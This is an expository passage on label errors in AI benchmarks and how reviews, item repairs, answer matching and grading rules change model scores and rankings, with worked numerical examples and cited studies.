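In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which most researchers use as its test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category.

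Volkov and colleagues compared old and new scores on the same 48,114 photographs, leaving out those with no valid category. Language models that accept images gained 5 to 6 points, while image models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. The new scoring accepts any valid label for a photograph, so some of these gains come from a more lenient rule.

Correcting the labels raised the score of the best model, EVA-02, only from 91.33% to 91.38%. The model must have lost nearly as many points as it gained, so it had often matched wrong labels. On photographs that showed one category and had a wrong old label, EVA-02 gave the right answer 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the labellers' habits from its training data.

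Benchmarks derived from ImageNet also contain errors. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues took the photographs on which GPT-5.4 and another model gave the same answer, and measured how often the benchmark's label differed from that answer. They then subtracted the rate at which the two models agree on a wrong answer in ImageNet itself.

Before the subtraction, the rates for six derived benchmarks were between 4.8% and 14.8%, compared with 2% to 5% for the matching ImageNet categories by the same method. These rates can't be compared directly with the 12% from the full re-annotation. The comparison with ImageNet also assumes that the two models share mistakes equally often on both kinds of photograph. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which had the highest rate, because its builders chose photographs that fool image models.

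### Do the rankings change?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), is often cited for the idea that label errors can reverse rankings. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. But when they corrected ImageNet and compared 34 models, the overall ranking hardly changed.

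The large reversals appeared only in rankings based on the mislabelled photographs alone, where a large model called NASNet fell from first place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some of this reversal is built into the comparison, because a model that matched a photograph's old label has to be wrong under the new one. The models that matched the most old labels therefore had the fewest chances to match the new ones.

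Northcutt and colleagues also calculated how rankings would change if more ImageNet photographs were mislabelled. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 once the share of mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to 9%. This is a reason to be wary of rankings on noisier datasets, but it doesn't show that errors had put ImageNet's leaderboard in the wrong order.

Corrections can reverse rankings on a whole benchmark. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from bottom on GSM8K before the platinum revision and second after it. They don't give the scores, so it is unclear how much the model's score changed.

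Vendrow and colleagues published a smaller GSM8K sample with 274 cleaned questions, on which the top models scored almost the same. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one error each, and five other models made two each, so a few faulty questions could decide most of the ranking. However, GSM8K answers are written numbers, so its grading and wording problems may not affect a multiple-choice test in the same way.

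Some rankings changed in the physics audit too. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of three models to first, mostly because the old script had rejected its formulas, but its final lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was only a quarter of a question. On CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3 was narrowly ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol before the corrections and fell to third afterwards. On CritPt, all six models stayed in the same order.

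After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol led on all six benchmarks. But on four of them, its own failures had determined which questions the reviewers checked, and that gave it an advantage.

### The bias of reviewing only marked errors

Reviewing only the answers marked wrong saves a lot of work, but it can only raise a model's score. Reviewers restore points for correct answers that were marked wrong, but they never see the wrong answers that were marked correct, so the model keeps those points too.

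Suppose a model takes a 100-item test on which 90 items are sound and 10 have a wrong key:

| Item and answer | Number | Point before review? | Point after review? | Deserves the point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item, right answer | 74 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound item, wrong answer | 16 | No | No | No |
| Wrong key, right answer | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong key, answer that matches it | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
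| Wrong key, some other wrong answer | 1 | No | No | No |
| **Score** | **100** | **77%** | **83%** | **80%** |

The reviewers check the 23 answers marked wrong and correctly give credit for six of them. This raises the score from 77% to 83%, but the true accuracy is 80%, so the score goes from three points too low to three points too high. If the model had matched more of the wrong keys, the correction could have made the score less accurate.

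Checking a random sample of the 77 accepted answers would fix this. Let $M$ be the number of answers marked correct, $R$ the number of points restored by the review, $f$ the share of the sample that turns out to be wrong, and $N$ the number of items. Then

$$\text{estimated true accuracy} = \frac{M + R - fM}{N}$$

A sample of 26 would contain one spurious success on average. If it contains exactly one, $f$ is 1/26, $fM$ is about 3, and the estimate is 80%. But a sample this small has a 28% chance of containing none, so on a 100-item test it would be safer to check all 77.

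Sampling is much more useful for a long test. With 10,000 items and the same proportions, reviewers could check 400 of the 7,700 accepted answers and estimate the three-point excess with a standard error of about 0.7 points. They should see the sampled answers mixed with the rejected ones, so that they can't tell which are which.

The MALLS results show that spurious successes occur in practice. Only 58 of the 100 reference formulas were correct, yet Gemma matched 66, so it must have matched at least eight incorrect ones, perhaps because the symbols it had to use led it to the same mistakes. Anyone who reviewed only Gemma's failures would have missed these errors, but Brunello and colleagues checked every entry.

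Northcutt and colleagues measured how many label problems a review can miss when it checks only items where a model disagrees with the label. Their 6% error estimate for ImageNet came from checking photographs that an algorithm had flagged for such disagreement. They then had experts examine one randomly chosen unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 categories, and 16% of these had a label problem. Since 89% of all photographs were unflagged, this raised the estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of the newly found problems, both the original label and an alternative were correct, so most of the increase doesn't come from plainly wrong labels.

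The platinum benchmarks have a milder form of this bias. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several models had missed, so a faulty question went unreviewed only if all of those models matched its key. They acknowledge that some probably did. Truong and colleagues later used their correlation method to find 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K, though some of the faults may be grader errors, which the platinum review wasn't designed to catch.

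Reviewing only the questions that one model failed, as in most of the physics audit, can also distort a ranking. Suppose that model is GPT-5.6-Sol, and it matches a wrong key on a question where Claude Fable 5 gives the true answer. Nobody reviews the question, because GPT-5.6-Sol passed it, so Fable 5 is still marked wrong. If the two models' answers were swapped, reviewers would find the fault and drop the question, and Fable 5 would lose the credit it got for matching the wrong key.

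On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from 0.25 points to 3 when the data were corrected. Some of that increase may come from how the questions were selected. Of the 116 questions kept, 104 were kept without review because GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the answer key at least once.

### How dropping items can make a test easier

Even a review that finds every faulty item can raise scores if those items were harder than the rest. This is often likely, because question writers make more mistakes on difficult material and experts find it harder to agree on how to fix it.

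For example, suppose a test has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones, and a model correctly answers 90% of the easy items and half of the hard ones, for a true accuracy of 74%. If 20 of the hard items have wrong keys and the model's answers match none of those keys, it gets 54 points from the easy items and 10 from the 20 hard items with correct keys, for a score of 64%.

If reviewers repair the 20 keys, the score rises to the correct value, 74%. If they drop the 20 items instead, the model scores 64 out of 80, or 80%. The extra six percentage points come entirely from the change in the mix of questions, since hard items then make up a quarter of the test instead of 40%.

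Researchers can expose part of this effect by also reporting the score on only the kept items under the old keys and the old grader. In the example, that score is already 80%, so readers would see that dropping items produced the whole gain. To judge how much of the gain was deserved, they would still need to know how hard the dropped items were.

Dropping wrongly keyed questions can also make a test harder. Many of those in MMLU's virology section were easy questions that someone had copied incorrectly.

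## Repairing questions and scoring more than one level of detail

The pneumonia item from earlier asks for a woman's most likely diagnosis and offers (A) pneumonia, (B) bacterial pneumonia, (C) pulmonary embolism and (D) asthma. The key is B, although A is also true. The people who maintain a benchmark could repair an item like this in several ways:

| Repair | The item afterwards | Older scores |
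|---|---|---|
| Change the key | A becomes the key | Can be recomputed from stored answers |
| Rewrite the stem | It adds a blood culture that grows pneumococcus and asks for the most specific diagnosis the findings support; the key stays B | Every model has to answer again |
| Replace the overlapping option | "Viral pneumonia" takes the place of "pneumonia"; the key stays B | Every model has to answer again |
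| Accept several options | A and B both earn the point | Can be recomputed, and can only rise |
| Drop the item | None | Can be recomputed, but on a different mix of questions |

When the key is wrong, as when it gives P as the symbol for potassium, the right repair is to change it. For nested options, changing the key only changes which models lose points. If the broad option became the key throughout, models that prefer the narrow option would lose points instead of models that prefer the broad one.

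Rewriting the stem can fully settle the level of detail, but it also changes what the item tests. When the stem includes the blood culture, a model no longer has to infer from the symptoms that bacteria are the likely cause. A different stem would make A the right key, so the maintainers have to decide which question the writer meant to ask. The repaired physics items had the same problem, since the reviewers often changed the question along with the key.

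Replacing "pneumonia" with "viral pneumonia" leaves the stem unchanged and probably stays closest to the writer's intention. If bacterial pneumonia is 70% likely and viral pneumonia 15%, "most likely" now makes B the only defensible answer. An expert still has to confirm that the findings favour a bacterial cause that clearly, and the new distractor may be harder to rule out than the old one.

Accepting both options avoids penalizing an answer based on a literal reading of the question. But it raises the chance of earning the point by guessing from 25% to 50%, and the item no longer tests whether a model can identify the likely cause. Dropping the item avoids these decisions, though it makes the test smaller and may make it easier or harder.

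After correcting an answer key, researchers can recompute old scores only if they kept the letter each model chose, not just whether it earned the point. If they change the stem or options, they have to run the old models again, which is impossible if a company has withdrawn them. A repaired benchmark therefore needs its own version number. Running a few available models on both versions would at least show how much the repair changes the scores.

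### Rules from educational testing

People who write exams for students have long had rules against overlapping options. In 1989, the testing researchers Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing distilled 46 textbooks into 43 rules, which the handout *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice* reproduces. Four of them would have prevented most of the trouble with the pneumonia item:

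- The item has "one and only one correct option."
- The options are independent and don't overlap.
- All the options are homogeneous in content.
- The stem tells the examinee exactly what the question is.

The rule about homogeneous content comes closest to requiring a shared level of detail. Another rule is to avoid overly specific or overly general distractors, because they can give the answer away to a shrewd test-taker. Haladyna and Downing also recommend distractors that are true statements but don't answer the question, which is good advice only if the stem is precise. "Pneumonia" is true of the woman, and the stem doesn't rule it out as an answer.

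Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, reduced the list to 31 guidelines and checked them against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. But *Advances in Item Design*, an article on the theory of writing test questions, describes this kind of knowledge as having "little scientific basis" and traces most of it to personal experience and the advice of mentors. That is a reason to doubt some of the finer points of style, but it matters much less for the rule about a single correct option, which follows from giving the point for only one letter.

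### What BenchMarker found

Balepur and colleagues reviewed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Their tool, BenchMarker, checks questions against 19 rules from an earlier study of nursing exams. A language model judges one rule at a time, using a definition and six examples. One rule requires a single correct answer, and another requires options of "similar length and detail." Others are about presentation, such as listing numbers in ascending order or avoiding "all of the above."

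The judges agree with people only moderately. On 3,419 human judgements of benchmark items, the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 53, where 100 is perfect agreement. On 4,123 judgements of student exam items, its kappa was 33. The model matched 86% of those judgements, but a judge that never reported a fault would have matched 93%. For the audit, Balepur and colleagues used whichever model had done best on each rule, which should help somewhat. Computer science researchers labelled the benchmark items, so the labels are a weak check on whether a distractor in a chemistry question is actually correct.

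Balepur and colleagues found that in seven of the 12 benchmarks, about 90% or more of the items broke at least two rules. The figure was 64% for MMLU and 25% for a set of SAT mathematics questions. Items from student exams generally had fewer writing errors than items that crowdworkers or programs produced. Many of the rules have no bearing on which option is correct, so the problem is less serious than these percentages suggest. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules, but HellaSwag asks how a passage continues, so its items can hardly obey the rule against having the options complete the stem.

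Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. Their average was lower on the flawed items in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds, by 3 to 18 points. Bad writing is a plausible cause, but difficult questions may also be harder to write well.

Removing the items with two or more errors changed the ranking slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Some of this movement seems to come from the mix of questions. In random subsets of the same size, Gemini 2.5 Pro already ranked second and Claude 4.5 Sonnet third. GPT-5 scored 91.6% on these subsets and 87.8% on the full set, presumably because the subsets had the same mix of benchmarks as the cleaned set. The judging may also be biased, since Gemini models judged 12 of the 19 rules and removing items that a Gemini model marks as unclear could favour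 another Gemini model.

### Repairs that add new faults

BenchMarker's most useful result for repairing benchmarks comes from comparing HellaSwag and MMLU with their revised versions, GoldenSwag and MMLU-Pro. GoldenSwag's builders filtered HellaSwag's items, and MMLU-Pro's builders had GPT-4 Turbo write extra distractors.

| Revision | Fault | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Several correct answers | 18% | 4% |
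| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Options of unequal length | 52% | 43% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Inconsistent grammar | 68% | 79% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Distractor that is in fact correct | 10% | 22% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Implausible distractor | 7% | 17% |

GoldenSwag fixed the faults it targeted but had more grammatical mismatches. In MMLU-Pro, the new distractors lowered the models' average accuracy from 79% to 63%, but some of that drop may come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

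All of these percentages come from a language model's detections, and the 10% and the 22% are probably both too high, since MMLU-Redux's human reviewers found far fewer such items. The increase is easier to believe, because adding options creates more chances for one of them to be correct. If each of the three distractors in a four-option item independently had a 3.5% chance of being flagged as correct, about 10% of items would have at least one flagged distractor. With nine distractors at the same rate, the figure would be 27%, which is more than BenchMarker found in MMLU-Pro. So GPT-4 Turbo's distractors may be no worse individually than those in MMLU, and the increase may come from their number.

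Language models also introduce errors when they repair items. Balepur and colleagues gave three models items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, along with a list of the errors BenchMarker had found in each. GPT-5.2 reduced the share of items with at least two errors from 97% to 64%. But only 26% of its rewritten items had no errors, and 56% had a new error. Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model did about as well. BenchMarker also checked the rewrites, so some of the new errors may be false alarms, but rewritten items still need the same review as new ones.

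### Asking the question without the options

Another approach is to remove the options, since they can help a model in ways that have little to do with the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among MMLU-Pro's options without seeing the question, and it picked the keyed answer 41% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models with and without options on 15 benchmarks and found that writing harder distractors doesn't reliably solve this problem.

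Chandak and colleagues recommend a method called answer matching, which has three steps:

1. The model gets the question without options and writes an answer.
2. A second model gets the question, the written answer and a reference answer, which is the text of the keyed option.
3. The second model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question.

The second model doesn't have to solve the question, so even a small one can judge whether an answer matches the reference. Chandak and colleagues tested this on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. They measured agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's π, which corrects for chance as kappa does and is 1 for perfect agreement. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72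 when it had to judge correctness without one. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because the tested model often chose the right option for problems it couldn't solve without options.

People graded the written answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions, and recent matching models agreed with them about as well as two people agreed with each other. The human graders also worked from the reference answer, because they couldn't be experts in every subject. High agreement therefore shows that the model applies the reference faithfully. If the reference wrongly gives the symbol for potassium as P, both the people and the model will reject the correct answer, K.

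Answer matching also leaves open how detailed an answer must be. If the reference is "bacterial pneumonia" and the model writes "pneumonia", the model doing the matching has to judge whether the missing detail matters, and the original stem doesn't indicate how much detail is required. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough without their options, which removed more than half of them and left a set weighted towards science and mathematics. For questions that aren't specific enough, they suggest adding detail to the question or listing several reference answers.

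Scores from answer matching aren't comparable with older multiple-choice scores, because writing an answer is a different and harder task than choosing one. On the GPQA Diamond questions that remained, scores fell by more than 20%, and some models changed rank. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague answers or several answers at once, which would matter once developers began optimising for the method.

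In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue for keeping multiple choice and improving it with methods from educational testing. With or without answer options, someone has to decide how specific the answer to the pneumonia item should be and say so in the question.

### Strict and lenient grading

When a model answers in its own words, a grader can be too strict or too lenient. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* that scores on short-answer questions about images mix up whether an answer is correct with whether it matches the reference answer.

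In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured both kinds of grading mistake on factual questions. In a pilot, people judged 115 of 141 answers correct and 26 wrong. A rule requiring an exact match with a reference answer rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing the reference text, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. The exact rule would report an accuracy of 48% and the looser rule 70%, compared with 82% based on the human judgments.

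The looser rule made fewer mistakes overall here because most of the answers were correct. At these error rates, it has that advantage when more than about 23% of the answers are correct. For a model below that threshold, the wrong answers the rule accepts would outnumber the correct ones it recovers. The threshold is very rough because the sample had only 26 wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues then compared more graders on 384 answers that people had checked against the facts. Some graders give partial credit, so the table shows average credit.

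| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Answer contains the reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Language model with the references, right or wrong only | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own grader, accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, it usually uses a short note that a language model has compiled from Wikipedia without access to the answer. Compared with the language model given only the references, FactForm withheld far less credit from correct answers but gave nearly three times as much credit to wrong ones. Its advantage came from cases where the references were incomplete or outdated. On answers that the dataset's original labels marked correct, the references-only grader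 was more accurate, so a benchmark with good references may not need a more elaborate grader.

Answers at the wrong level of detail are hard for automatic checkers to catch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, built a checker for models that answer a question through a series of searches, testing whether the retrieved text supports each step. Among 69 questions with a wrong final answer, it found a problem in 56. In six of the 13 it missed, the model had found a less detailed fact than the question required, such as a year instead of a full date of birth.

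This is a natural mistake for a checker that tests whether the evidence implies a claim, because evidence that gives a full date also implies the year. The checker needs a separate test for whether a year is specific enough to answer the question. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. Ji and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if its text didn't match the reference, so some of the coarse answers may have been true.

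Graders often label such answers inconsistently. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice on the same answers, "coarser" and "partial" were among the labels that changed most often between runs. FactForm reduces the effect of these changes on scores by giving similar scores to judgements that are easy to confuse. An answer less detailed than every reference gets 0.85 if the note doesn't settle the matter. FactForm then adjusts this score slightly, using the grading model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

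Scoring methods don't agree on how much credit a coarse answer should get. Answering "pneumonia" instead of "bacterial pneumonia" would earn nothing under AA-Omniscience's main score, 0.61 on Yona and colleagues' informativeness scale with the setting used earlier, and about 0.85 from FactForm if its note didn't cover the case.

The size of the partial credit affects which answer a model should give. Suppose a multiple-choice test gives full credit for "bacterial pneumonia" and partial credit for "pneumonia", and a model assigns them probabilities of 70% and 90% of being true. The narrow option has an expected score of 0.70. If the partial credit is 0.61, the broad option has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.61, or 0.55, so the model should choose the narrow option. If the partial credit is 0.85, the broad option's expected score rises to 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.77, and the model should choose it instead.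 Unless the prompt states how much credit each level earns, the score will again depend partly on how well a model guesses the scoring rule.
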